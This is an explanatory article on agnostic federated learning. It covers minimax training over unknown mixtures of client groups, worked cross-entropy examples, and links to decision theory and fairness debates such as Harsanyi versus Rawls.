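# Agnostic federated learning: training one model for an unknown mixture of client populations

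## Federated training and the unknown mix of users at deployment

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with its many separate owners. These owners, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends them a model, each client trains it a little on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model. Agnostic federated learning is a variant for cases where nobody knows the mix of client types among the model's eventual users. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proposed training the model for the least favourable mix, whereas ordinary federated learning trains it for the mix in the training data.

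Federated learning began with phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which gave the method its name, used the phone keyboard as one of its main examples. What people type includes passwords and private messages, which is a good reason not to collect it, but it is much better training material for a keyboard than Wikipedia, whose prose is unlike text messages. It also comes with its own labels, since the next word a person types is the correct answer for a model predicting that word. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a next-word model of about 1.4 million parameters that processed 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users in five days. Its top suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0%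 for a simpler model built on word counts.

### One round of federated averaging

A model $h$ takes an input $x$ (the words typed so far) and returns a prediction, such as a probability for every word that might follow. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ compares the prediction with the right answer $y$ and returns a non-negative number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 1/2, and about 4.6 when it is 1/100.

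Suppose client $k$ holds $m_k$ examples out of $m$ in total, and write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss on those examples of a model with parameters $w$. One round of federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, then goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each client computes the gradient $g_k$ of its own loss $F_k$ (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and takes a step of size $\eta$ the other way, to $w_t - \eta g_k$.
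3. The server collects the new parameters and averages them, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples.

If every client takes part, the result is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\,(w_t - \eta g_k) = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\, g_k .$$

The last sum is the gradient of $f(w) = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m} F_k(w)$, the average loss over all the clients' examples. So the server has taken the same gradient descent step it would have taken if the data had been pooled.

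In practice each client takes many steps before it reports back, because sending models over a phone connection is slow and computing on the phone is fast by comparison. When McMahan and colleagues trained a language model on the posts of over 500,000 social-network authors, reaching 10.5% accuracy took 820 rounds with one step per round and 35 with many. With many steps, however, the equality above no longer holds exactly. McMahan and colleagues also trained on the lines of Shakespeare's characters, with each speaking role as a client, and found that training could stall or diverge when clients made a very large number of passes over their own lines between averages. The aim is still to lower $f$, which weights each client by $m_k/m$. A client with 900 examples therefore counts nine times as much as a client with 100, regardless of who ends up using the model.

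### Groups, mixture weights and the simplex

The examples on a client are a sample of what that client could produce. To talk about future use one needs the source of the sample, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}_k$ over pairs of inputs and right answers. The expected loss of a model on $\mathcal{D}_k$ is its average loss over endless fresh draws from that distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_k}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_k}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big].$$

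Each such distribution is a group, which may be one client, a pool of clients (all phones in Argentina, say) or a type of data such as email.

With $p$ groups, a population of users corresponds to a list of mixture weights $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_p)$, one share per group, none negative and all adding up to one. The set of all such lists is the simplex, $\Delta_p$. For two groups it is a line segment running from "everyone is in group 1" to "everyone is in group 2", and for three groups it is a triangle. Mixing the groups with weights $\lambda$ gives the distribution $\mathcal{D}_\lambda = \sum_k \lambda_k \mathcal{D}_k$, and the expected loss mixes in the same way:

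$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_\lambda}(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \lambda_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_k}(h).$$

Ordinary federated training optimizes for one point of the simplex, the training mixture $\lambda_k = m_k/m$. (Mohri and colleagues call the resulting distribution "uniform", which can mislead, because weighting all examples equally gives more weight to clients with more data.) The deployment mixture, which is the set of weights that hold once the model is in use, can differ greatly from the training mixture. Suppose a model has an expected loss of 0.2 on group 1 and 1.0 on group 2. If group 1 supplied 90% of the training data, the loss under the training mixture is 0.28 and the model looks fine. If group 1 turns out to be 30% of the users, the loss is 0.76, even though the model and both groups are unchanged.

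### A few hospitals or a billion phones

How much a server knows about its training mixture depends on who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, such as hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records or firms looking for new drugs. They are nearly always online, the server can address each by name, and each can take part in every round.

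Cross-device training runs on phones and similar devices, and Avent and colleagues estimate that the population ranges from a million to ten billion. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 devices. Between 100,000 and 10 million contribute to any one model, so in a large population most devices never contribute, and one that does will probably do so only once. A device typically has only a few hundred examples, according to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021). That is too few to estimate a distribution accurately for each phone, so in this setting a group is usually a pool of phones or a type of text.

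The server also has little control over which devices take part in training, because it reaches them through a sampling process that it mostly has to take as given (*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, 2021). A consortium of hospitals can at least look up how many records each member contributed, but with phones the sampling process determines the training mixture.

### Why the training mixture is the wrong one

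Google's system trains on a phone only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home wi-fi, so that training doesn't drain the battery or add data charges. As Ro and colleagues point out, people use their keyboards whether or not these conditions hold. The difference matters because some kinds of users meet the conditions more often than others. Bonawitz and colleagues saw the number of participating phones vary fourfold over a day in a mostly American population, since phones tend to charge at night. Speakers of American and British English plug in at different times, and in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. Google's training code also ran only on phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory.

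Phones that qualify must then finish training in time. The server in Google's system typically invites 130% of the devices it needs and ignores those that finish late. *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2021) found that cheap phones and phones on poor connections fail or miss the deadline more often. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports a similar difference in a live product, where the phones that trained Google's model for keyboard search suggestions had different specifications from the phones that later ran it.

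Some of these effects work in opposite directions. Someone who types a lot has more examples and so more weight in the average, but their phone also takes longer to process them and is more likely to miss the cutoff. A phone that connects at an odd hour has less competition for a place in the round, unless too few phones are online for a round to start. Avent and colleagues mention all four possibilities. Together, they make it hard to tell whether the training mixture over- or underrepresents a given group, let alone by how much.

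There is little evidence from around 2019 on whether this mismatch does harm. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that they had not so far seen biased participation cause problems in practice, but that this probably depended on the application and the population. As a safeguard, they tested each finished model against the old one on live users before release. This is a better check than testing on the devices that did the training, because those tests inherit the same bias. But if the measure is an average over all live users, it can miss a loss that falls on a small group. Avent and colleagues listed a systematic measurement of the bias as future work. The case for a mismatch therefore rested mainly on how the systems select their data, and much less on measured harm.

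Mohri and colleagues imagined a learner with access to many expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are software engineers or other technical people, and a few other phones, 5% of whose owners are technical. Most phones in the world are of the second kind. If, for illustration, expensive phones supply 90% of the training data but make up 20% of the phones in use, technical people account for 63.5% of the training data and 18% of the people the model serves.

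A developer who knew the deployment mixture could reweight to match it. Avent and colleagues suggest scaling up the contributions of under-represented kinds of device and scaling down those of over-represented kinds, as pollsters do with their samples. But nobody can supply the deployment mixture if the model goes to people who have not signed up yet, or if the mix drifts after release.

### The precursor: combining predictors for any mixture

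The idea of preparing for every mixture at once is older than federated learning. In 2008, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh studied a learner with no labelled data in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*. The learner has $k$ ready-made predictors, each with an expected loss of at most $\epsilon$ on its own source, such as book reviews or reviews of kitchen goods. It also knows the input distribution of each source. The target is an unknown mixture of the sources. This setting had a practical basis in speech recognition, where the original recordings ran to hundreds of gigabytes and were often gone by the time anyone wanted to combine the models.

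Averaging the predictors with fixed weights can fail badly, even when each predictor is perfect on its own source. Suppose there are two inputs, $a$ with right answer 1 and $b$ with right answer 0. Source A contains only $a$, and its predictor always answers 1. Source B contains only $b$, and its predictor always answers 0. An average with weight $z$ on the first predictor answers $z$ on both inputs, so it is off by $1-z$ on $a$ and by $z$ on $b$. On an even mixture of the two sources, its mean error is 1/2 for every $z$.

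Their remedy was to let the weights depend on the input, so that each predictor counts for more where its own source is likelier to have produced the input:

$$h_z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x)}\, h_i(x),$$

where $D_i(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under source $i$. In the example this rule consults only the first predictor on $a$ and only the second on $b$, and makes no errors. Mansour and colleagues proved that, for a fixed labelling of the inputs, some single choice of $z$ keeps the loss at $\epsilon$ or within a hair of it on every mixture of the sources.

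The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some $z$ exists for which the rule does about equally well on all the sources. If $\gamma$ is the rule's loss on the mixture with weights $z$, its loss on each source is at most slightly more than $\gamma$. The same bound holds for any mixture, because the loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on its sources. Since the loss function is convex, $\gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon$, so the rule's loss on any mixture is also at most about $\epsilon$.

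In a sequel, *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) extended the guarantee to targets that are not mixtures of the sources. The bound on the loss grows with the target's distance from the nearest mixture. For instance, if no input is more than twice as likely under the target as under that mixture, the bound roughly doubles.

The 2008 proof did not provide a way to find $z$. Finding it meant solving a hard fixed-point problem, according to *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017), and a practical algorithm that covered the cross-entropy loss did not appear until Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang's *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018). Mansour and colleagues had also considered training on the combined labelled data instead. They set that aside partly because it seemed to require knowing the target mixture,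 and they did not see how to use labelled data to get a predictor with low error whatever the mixture.

Mohri and colleagues took up that abandoned approach in 2019. In federated learning, every group has labelled data on its clients. The learner can therefore search a whole class of models (all settings of a given neural network, say) for the one with the best worst-case performance across the mixtures. It does not have to blend predictors trained by others, with a guarantee only as good as the worst of them. The class may include the 2008 blends but does not have to, and the finished model can be used without estimating how likely each source was to produce a given input.

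The method is called "agnostic" because it does not assume which mixture weights $\lambda$, in the simplex or a chosen part of it, will describe the users. It still assumes that the users are some mixture of the groups used in training.

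## Minimizing the worst loss over all mixtures

When one model is better for some mixtures of users and a second model for others, a developer who does not know the deployment mixture has no direct way to choose between them. Mohri and colleagues compare models by their loss on whichever mixture is worst for them. The mixture set, $\Lambda$, contains the mixtures against which the developer wants protection, and it can be the whole simplex or some part of it. The worst-mixture loss of a model $h$ is

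$$\mathcal{L}_{\Lambda}(h) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \lambda_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_k}(h).$$

In worst-mixture training, the developer searches a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ for the one that makes this number smallest:

$$h_{\Lambda} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \lambda_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_k}(h).$$

The developer has only samples, so they replace each group's expected loss with the average loss on that group's examples. Each group has its own average, so its number of examples no longer determines how much it counts.

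The maximum is easy to find because the sum is linear in $\lambda$. Moving one percentage point of the users from group 1 to group 2 changes the loss by 0.01 times the difference between the two groups' losses, whatever the shares were before. Along any straight line through the mixture set, the loss therefore rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level, so its maximum lies at an extreme point of the set, meaning a point that is not between two others. In the earlier example, the model has a loss of 0.2 on group 1 and 1.0 on group 2. If group 2 may make up anything from 10% to 40% of the users, the worst case is 40%, with a loss of 0.52. For the same reason, a developer who guards against two mixtures is also protected against every blend of the two.

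The extreme points of the simplex are the $p$ mixtures in which all users belong to a single group. When $\Lambda$ is the whole simplex, then,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta_p}(h) = \max_{k}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_k}(h),$$

and protecting a model against every mixture amounts to protecting the group on which it does worst.

### A predictable group and a coin

Mohri and colleagues use a small example to show that average-loss training can have an unnecessarily high worst-mixture loss, even with unlimited data. There is one input and there are two labels, 0 and 1. In group 1 the label is always 1, and in group 2 it is the result of a fair coin toss. Because every example has the same input, a model is just one number $q$, the probability that it gives to label 1. Its cross-entropy losses on the two groups are

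$$L_1(q) = -\ln q, \qquad L_2(q) = -\tfrac12 \ln q - \tfrac12 \ln(1-q).$$

Suppose the groups supply equally many examples. Three quarters of all labels are then 1, and the average loss, $-\frac34 \ln q - \frac14 \ln(1-q)$, is lowest at $q = 3/4$. This model has a loss of $\ln\frac43 \approx 0.288$ on group 1 and $\frac12 \ln 4 + \frac12 \ln\frac43 \approx 0.837$ on group 2.

Worst-mixture training over the whole simplex gives $q = 1/2$. When $q$ is above 1/2, group 2 has the larger loss, and lowering $q$ reduces it. When $q$ is below 1/2, group 1 has the larger loss, and raising $q$ reduces it. At 1/2 both losses are $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The worst-mixture loss has fallen by $\ln\frac{2}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.144$. More data could not have produced this reduction, because the calculation already uses the true distributions.

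The proposition concerns only the worst case. Over the full range of deployment mixtures, the two models compare as follows:

| Share of group 2 among users | Loss of the average-loss model ($q = 3/4$) | Loss of the worst-mixture model ($q = 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| 25% | 0.425 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| 75% | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0.837 | 0.693 |

If group 2's share is $s$, the first model's loss is $(1-s)\ln\frac43 + s \ln\frac{4}{\sqrt3}$. Setting this equal to $\ln 2$ and solving for $s$ gives the break-even share,

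$$s = \frac{\ln (3/2)}{\ln \sqrt{3}} \approx 0.738 .$$

The worst-mixture model has the lower overall loss only if group 2, the coin group, makes up more than about 74% of deployment. Its loss is 0.144 lower if every user belongs to group 2, but 0.405 higher if every user belongs to group 1. Its prediction of 1/2 is also what a model would give if it had learned nothing.

If the coin group has share $s$ of the mixture, label 1 occurs with probability $1 - s/2$, and the best model for that mixture predicts exactly that probability. Its loss is 0 at $s = 0$, because every label is then 1, and rises to 0.562 at $s = 1/2$ and 0.693 at $s = 1$. The hardest mixture therefore consists entirely of coin tosses. Worst-mixture training produces the best model for that mixture, so deleting all of the predictable group's data would not change the result.

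No model can bring the coin group's loss below 0.693, but the worst-mixture loss treats this unavoidable noise the same as errors that a better model would avoid. We can instead subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss any model could reach on that group, then minimize the largest difference. The prediction becomes 4/5, and both groups' losses are $\ln\frac54 \approx 0.223$ above their lowest possible values.

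The conflict also arises only if the model can't tell the groups apart. If the input revealed the group, a model trained to minimize average loss would predict 1 for group 1 and 1/2 for group 2, the best possible prediction for each. Its worst-mixture loss would be 0.693, but the loss would be the same if it predicted 0.9 or 0.6 for group 1, because group 2 would still be the worst group. Minimizing the worst-mixture loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee the best prediction for group 1.

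### The game and the least favourable mixture

Worst-mixture training can be described as a two-player game. Let $L(w, \lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w)$, where $w$ is the model's parameters and $L_k(w)$ is its loss on group $k$. The learner chooses $w$ to make $L$ small, and a second player, whom Mohri and colleagues call nature, chooses $\lambda$ from $\Lambda$ to make it large. The second player is only a device for finding the worst case, so there is no need to assume that real users form that mixture.

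In the training problem, the learner chooses the model $w$ first and nature then chooses the mixture $\lambda$, which gives $\min_w \max_\lambda L(w,\lambda)$. If nature chose first, the learner could train for that mixture, and the result would be $\max_\lambda \min_w L(w,\lambda)$. The second value is never larger than the first, because knowing the mixture before choosing the model can't hurt the learner.

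For convex losses, the two numbers are equal by the minimax theorem. (A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two parameter settings is never above the average of its values at those settings.) The theorem also requires that the allowed parameters and mixtures form convex sets, and some technical conditions. If $\Lambda$ is not convex, we can replace it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. This leaves the worst case unchanged because the loss is linear in the mixture weights.

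Call the common value $v$. Let $w^*$ be the learner's best choice when moving first, and $\lambda^*$ nature's. Because $w^*$ guarantees the learner a loss of at most $v$, $L(w^*, \lambda^*) \le v$. Because every model has a loss of at least $v$ on $\lambda^*$, $L(w^*, \lambda^*) \ge v$. So $w^*$ has a loss of exactly $v$ on $\lambda^*$, the lowest of any model, which means it solves an ordinary training problem with fixed weights $\lambda^*$. If the developer knew $\lambda^*$ in advance, average-loss training with those weights would be enough, at least when the best model for $\lambda^*$ is unique. The developer doesn't know $\lambda^*$, so algorithms for the game have to adjust the weights during training.

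This $\lambda^*$ is the least favourable mixture. Mohri and colleagues describe it as the centre of $\Lambda$, in a geometry that depends on the loss function, and contrast it with the training mixture, which may lie elsewhere. "Centre" can be misleading, since in the coin example $\lambda^*$ is at one end of the line segment. It lies inside the segment when each group pulls the prediction away from what is best for the other. Suppose label 1 appears 20% of the time in group 2 instead of 50%. The hardest mixture is then 37.5% group 1 and 62.5% group 2, because those shares make the two labels equally common. The model still predicts 1/2, but now as a compromise between the groups, and without group 1's data it would predict 0.2.

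When $\Lambda$ is the whole simplex, a group can have positive weight in $\lambda^*$ only if its loss under $w^*$ equals the largest group loss. Otherwise, moving that weight to a group with a higher loss would raise $L$.

The equivalence can fail for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Suppose a class contains three models. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both. C has the lowest worst-group loss, so it minimizes the worst-mixture objective. But on any mixture of the groups, either A or B has a loss of at most 0.5, so no reweighting of the data would lead ordinary training to C.

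### Is the worst case a reasonable guide?

Choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome is an old rule in decision theory, called maximin when outcomes are gains and minimax when they are losses. The statistician Abraham Wald defended it in 1950 for problems in which no probability distribution over the possible states of the world exists, or in which the experimenter does not know it. A developer whose model will go to unknown users seems to be in that position.

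Another rule for the same position is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists next to Wald's. It treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. In the coin example, each group gets a share of one half, so the prediction is 3/4. The principle's weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts the possibilities. If the developer splits the coin group into two identical groups, say coin tossers in the north and in the south, each of the three groups gets one third and the prediction drops to 2/3. Worst-mixture training over the simplex gives 1/2 before and after the split, because a copy of a group cannot change the maximum loss.

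*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gave the rule a more general foundation. It begins with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but in an unknown proportion. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, and many prefer a bet on either colour from urn A to a bet on either colour from urn B. No single probability for urn B fits this pattern, because black and red would both have to be less likely than one half. A range of probabilities does fit if people judge each bet by its worst case. For example, if the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, either bet on urn B has a worst-case chance of 30%, while a bet on urn A has a chance of 50%.

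Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people rank uncertain options by their worst expected value over a set of probability distributions exactly when their preferences satisfy five conditions. The first three, which are standard, are that the ranking is complete and consistent, that it has no sudden jumps, and that an option at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The fourth, certainty-independence, is that a preference for one bet over another survives mixing both with the same sure prize. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. In the urn example, mixing the bets on black and red by tossing a coin gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of what urn B contains.

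The theorem applies to training if the options are models, the states are the groups to which a user might belong, and the value is the negative loss. The set of distributions is then $\Lambda$, and the rule is worst-mixture training. But the five conditions allow a set of any size, even a single distribution, so a developer who trains only for the training mixture also satisfies them. The theorem therefore supports minimizing the worst loss over a set of mixtures, but choosing the whole simplex as $\Lambda$ requires a further argument.

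The economist John Harsanyi thought that no such argument could succeed. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the person should stay, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. Someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi's basic objection was that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on very unlikely events, however little probability the person gives them. He also argued that maximin is sensible only where it leads to much the same choice as maximizing expected value, and that where the two rules differ widely, maximin is always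 wrong.

Likewise, in the coin example, a developer who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the coin group exceeds 74% of users would still get the prediction 1/2 from worst-mixture training over the simplex. By the argument about the game, this developer is acting as if certain that every user belongs to the coin group.

The usual reply to Harsanyi's objection is to make the set smaller. Suppose death is worth 0, life with the poor job 99 and life with the excellent job 100. If the traveller admits every probability of a crash from 0 to 1, Chicago is worth 0 in the worst case. If the evidence rules out anything above one in 10,000, Chicago is worth at least 99.99 and the traveller should go. In the coin example, if the developer has good reason to believe that group 2 will not exceed 60% of the users, the least favourable mixture is 60% coin tosses, and the predictable group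 regains 40% of the weight. The prediction is then 0.7, and the losses are 0.357 on group 1 and 0.780 on group 2. Choosing the boundaries of the set is a separate problem, but Harsanyi's objection is much weaker against a set that excludes far-fetched mixtures.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) identified the assumption that makes the rule so cautious. Under this assumption, which they call Caution, a person choosing between an uncertain option and one with a known value takes the known value unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every distribution in the set. The choice between the two coin models has this form, with the whole simplex as the set. The prediction 1/2 has a loss of 0.693 for every group, while 3/4 is better for most mixtures and worse for some, so a cautious developer takes 1/2. Gilboa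 and colleagues regard Caution as a demanding assumption. Without it, a person can accept that the evidence allows a wide set of distributions and still base the decision on a narrower set within it.

Harsanyi recommended putting probabilities on the possibilities and maximizing expected value. A developer who did this would put probabilities on the possible deployment mixtures, and since the loss is linear in $\lambda$, only the average mixture would matter. A developer who is sure of an even split would train the same model as one who thinks it equally likely that all users belong to group 1 and that all belong to group 2. But the second developer has a 50% chance of releasing a model with a loss of 0.837. A developer who minds that risk for its own sake, or who can't defend any particular probabilities, has a reason to look at the worst case. One with decent evidence that the coin group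 will stay below 74% has little reason, as far as uncertainty goes, to release the model that predicts 1/2.

### Good-intent fairness

Mohri and colleagues also offer their objective as a notion of fairness, which they call "good-intent fairness". If a protected characteristic, such as gender or race, takes $p$ values, each value defines a group, and $\Lambda$ contains the $p$ mixtures that consist of a single group. The loss is linear in the mixture weights, so using the whole simplex would give the same objective. Training then minimizes the largest loss on any group, so low losses on some groups can't make up for a high loss on another.

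Worst-mixture training deals with only one of two sources of bias, the training procedure. For example, an image recognition system trained mostly on pictures of people of certain races will work less well for everyone else. Worst-mixture training counteracts this by weighting each category by how badly the model does on it, even if the category has few examples. Comparing the categories' losses also reveals the problem.

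The second source is the data. In Mohri and colleagues' example, a model predicts salaries from education, location, age and gender, and the women in the data earn less than men whatever their education. They state that their approach does not reduce this kind of bias. The loss measures the distance between the predicted and recorded salaries. If the records show women earning 40,000 and equally qualified men earning 50,000, a model that predicts 40,000 for the women has no loss on them, while one that predicts 50,000 has a large loss, so worst-mixture training would favour the model that reproduces the discrimination.

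Mohri and colleagues add that the method does not make the other categories worse off as long as their losses do not affect the worst-off category. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because models can tie on the worst-group loss. In the coin example, when the input reveals the group, a prediction of 0.6 for the predictable group is needlessly bad but does not raise the worst-group loss. The philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice addresses the same difficulty, as Harsanyi reports it, by comparing two societies first by their worst-off member, then, if they tie, by the second-worst-off, and so on. When the input does not reveal the group, good-intent fairness can also equalize losses by making one group worse off. The two coin groups end up with the same loss partly because group 1's loss rises from 0.288 to 0.693.

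### Shares of users and moral weights

In these fairness applications, $\lambda$ no longer has to match the actual mix of users. A developer may know that half of the users are women and still take the maximum over every $\lambda$ in the simplex. Here $\lambda_k$ is a moral weight that expresses how much a loss to group $k$ should count in judging the model. This weight can differ from the group's share of the users.

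The formula is the same whether $\lambda$ is a forecast of who will use the model or a set of moral weights, but the reasons for choosing $\lambda$ differ. A forecast is a matter of fact, so a wide mixture set reflects the developer's ignorance, and the developer should narrow it as evidence comes in. Counting users after release can show that the forecast was wrong, but it can't show that a moral weight is wrong. Setting aside shares that the developer does know requires a moral argument for putting the worst-off first, because the arguments of Wald and of Gilboa and Schmeidler concern people who don't know the probabilities.

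Rawls turned the moral question into a question about uncertainty by asking which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He believed they would reason by maximin and so judge every arrangement by how it treats the worst-off, which he called the difference principle. Harsanyi had used the same thought experiment before Rawls, but he thought people in that situation should maximize expected value. If the person choosing a model had an equal chance of being any of its users, Harsanyi's rule would weight each group by its share of the users.

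One of Harsanyi's counterexamples resembles the coin example. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the second patient, who is worse off, although it would do far more good for the first. Rawls defended such results by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource is not the same as using that person, and that even if it were, giving absolute priority to one person's minor need over another's major need would violate the principle more seriously.

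The coin group is like the second patient, since most of its loss can't be reduced and helping it does a lot of harm to the other group. But a group can also have a high loss because the model has seen few of its examples. Favoring that group in training may then lower its loss a lot while raising everyone else's only slightly, which makes putting the worst group first much easier to defend. So the moral case for the rule depends on why a group's loss is high, and we can't tell that from the loss alone.

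People who disagree about moral weights may still agree on a range. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases where the welfare of different people can be compared, but not exactly. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's illustration: when Rome burned, did Nero's gain outweigh the losses of all the other Romans? One can answer without knowing the exact weights. In Sen's model the weights may lie anywhere in a certain range, and one outcome ranks above another if it has the higher weighted total for every choice of weights in the range, which gives a partial ranking. If the coin group's weight lies between 30% and 60%, for instance, the prediction 3/4 has a lower weighted loss than 1/2 throughout the range, so it ranks higher. A range from 30% to 90% includes the break-even share of 74%, so the better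 prediction depends on the weight and the two models remain unranked. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow Sen in arguing that partial rankings can be useful in practice, for example in a pandemic, when people disagree about how much inequality matters. But a developer has to release some model and may need a complete ranking. Gilboa and colleagues wrote about probabilities, but their mathematics also applies to moral weights. It produces a complete ranking from the same range by ranking each model according to its worst weighted loss. With weights from 30% to 90%, that loss is 0.782 for the prediction 3/4 and 0.693 for the prediction 1/2, so 1/2 ranks higher.

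## Choosing the groups and the set of possible mixtures

Before worst-mixture training, the developer has to divide the data into groups and choose the mixture set $\Lambda$. The groups matter at least as much as the set, because mixture weights can describe a change in the groups' shares but not a change inside a group. If the groups are regions, no choice of weights can represent a switch from email to chat within every region.

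### What counts as a group

The simplest choice is to make each client a group. This is reasonable for ten hospitals with thousands of records each. With a million phones, however, protecting against every mixture in the simplex would mean minimizing the loss on the single worst phone, and a few hundred examples give only a rough estimate of that loss. The largest of a million rough estimates may well be high because that phone's examples happened to be hard, not because the model serves its owner badly.

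Mohri and colleagues recommend groups that have many examples and are fairly homogeneous. A developer can find such groups by clustering clients with similar data or by using knowledge of the product. For a phone keyboard, they suggest grouping by the user's native language or by the app the user is typing in, such as a chat app or a web form.

It is hard to have both properties at once. Merging groups gives each one more examples but makes it less homogeneous. Splitting them does the reverse. Twenty regions and five apps make 100 combinations, some of which may contain hardly any text. Splitting also makes training over the simplex more cautious. A group's loss is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so at least one part has a loss at least as high as the group's. Splitting a group can therefore raise a given model's worst-group loss but cannot lower it.

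### Data partitions and client partitions

Ro and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping data from many clients. In a client partition, each client belongs to exactly one group. They used this for a Spanish keyboard, grouping clients by regional variant, such as those of Argentina and the United States. In a data partition, the groups are types of data, and a client can hold several of them. For example, on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, questions form one group and answers the other, and the same person may write both. The deployment mixture changes when people join or leave, or when some become more active than others. With a data partition, it can also change because the same people start asking less and answering more.

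Under either partition, a few groups stand in for a very large number of clients. Write $L_i(h)$ for the expected loss of model $h$ on group $i$, and suppose that client $j$'s distribution $\mathcal{C}_j$ is a mixture of the $p$ groups with weights $\mu_{j1}, \dots, \mu_{jp}$. The client's loss is then a weighted average of the group losses, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{C}_j}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \mu_{ji}\, L_i(h) \le \max_i L_i(h).$$

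Since this is true of every client,

$$\max_j \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{C}_j}(h) \le \max_i L_i(h).$$

If a model has a loss of at most 1 on every group, it has an expected loss of at most 1 on every client, including those that never took part in training. In a client partition, the worst client's loss equals the worst group's loss, because each client has the distribution of its group. In a data partition, the worst group's loss can be much larger. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 on chat messages and 1.5 on email, and email never makes up more than 40% of what anyone writes. The worst client's loss is then at most 0.9, but training over the simplex guards against a client who writes only email, even though no such client exists.

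The inequality holds only if clients are mixtures of the groups. In a partition by app, a lawyer's emails and a teenager's emails would have to come from the same distribution. If they don't, the model can have a loss of 2.5 on the lawyer's emails even though its loss on email in general is 1.5.

### A small population inside a large group

Suppose two groups supply 90% and 10% of the training data, and a model has a loss of 0.5 on group 1 and 1.5 on group 2. Suppose also that 5% of group 1's text is in a dialect, and that the model's loss is 2.4 on the dialect and 0.4 on the rest of group 1. Group 1's loss is then $0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 2.4 = 0.5$. Group 2 has the higher group loss, but the dialect speakers are considerably worse off than group 2, which the group losses don't show.

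Worst-mixture training may even harm the dialect speakers, because it shifts weight from group 1 to group 2. If their loss rises from 2.4 to 3.0 as a result, group 1's loss rises by only 0.03. The simplex also doesn't cover a future in which the dialect makes up 30% of the text, since no mixture of these two groups is more than 5% dialect. Making the dialect its own group would solve both problems, but the developer would have to know about the dialect and be able to identify its text.

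### Limits on each share

Once the groups are fixed, the developer can decide how far their shares may vary. For the two groups above, the loss under the training mixture is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. Over the whole simplex, the worst-mixture loss is 1.5, the larger of the two group losses. The simplex is the right set for a developer who knows nothing about the deployment shares and thinks any group could be the entire user population.

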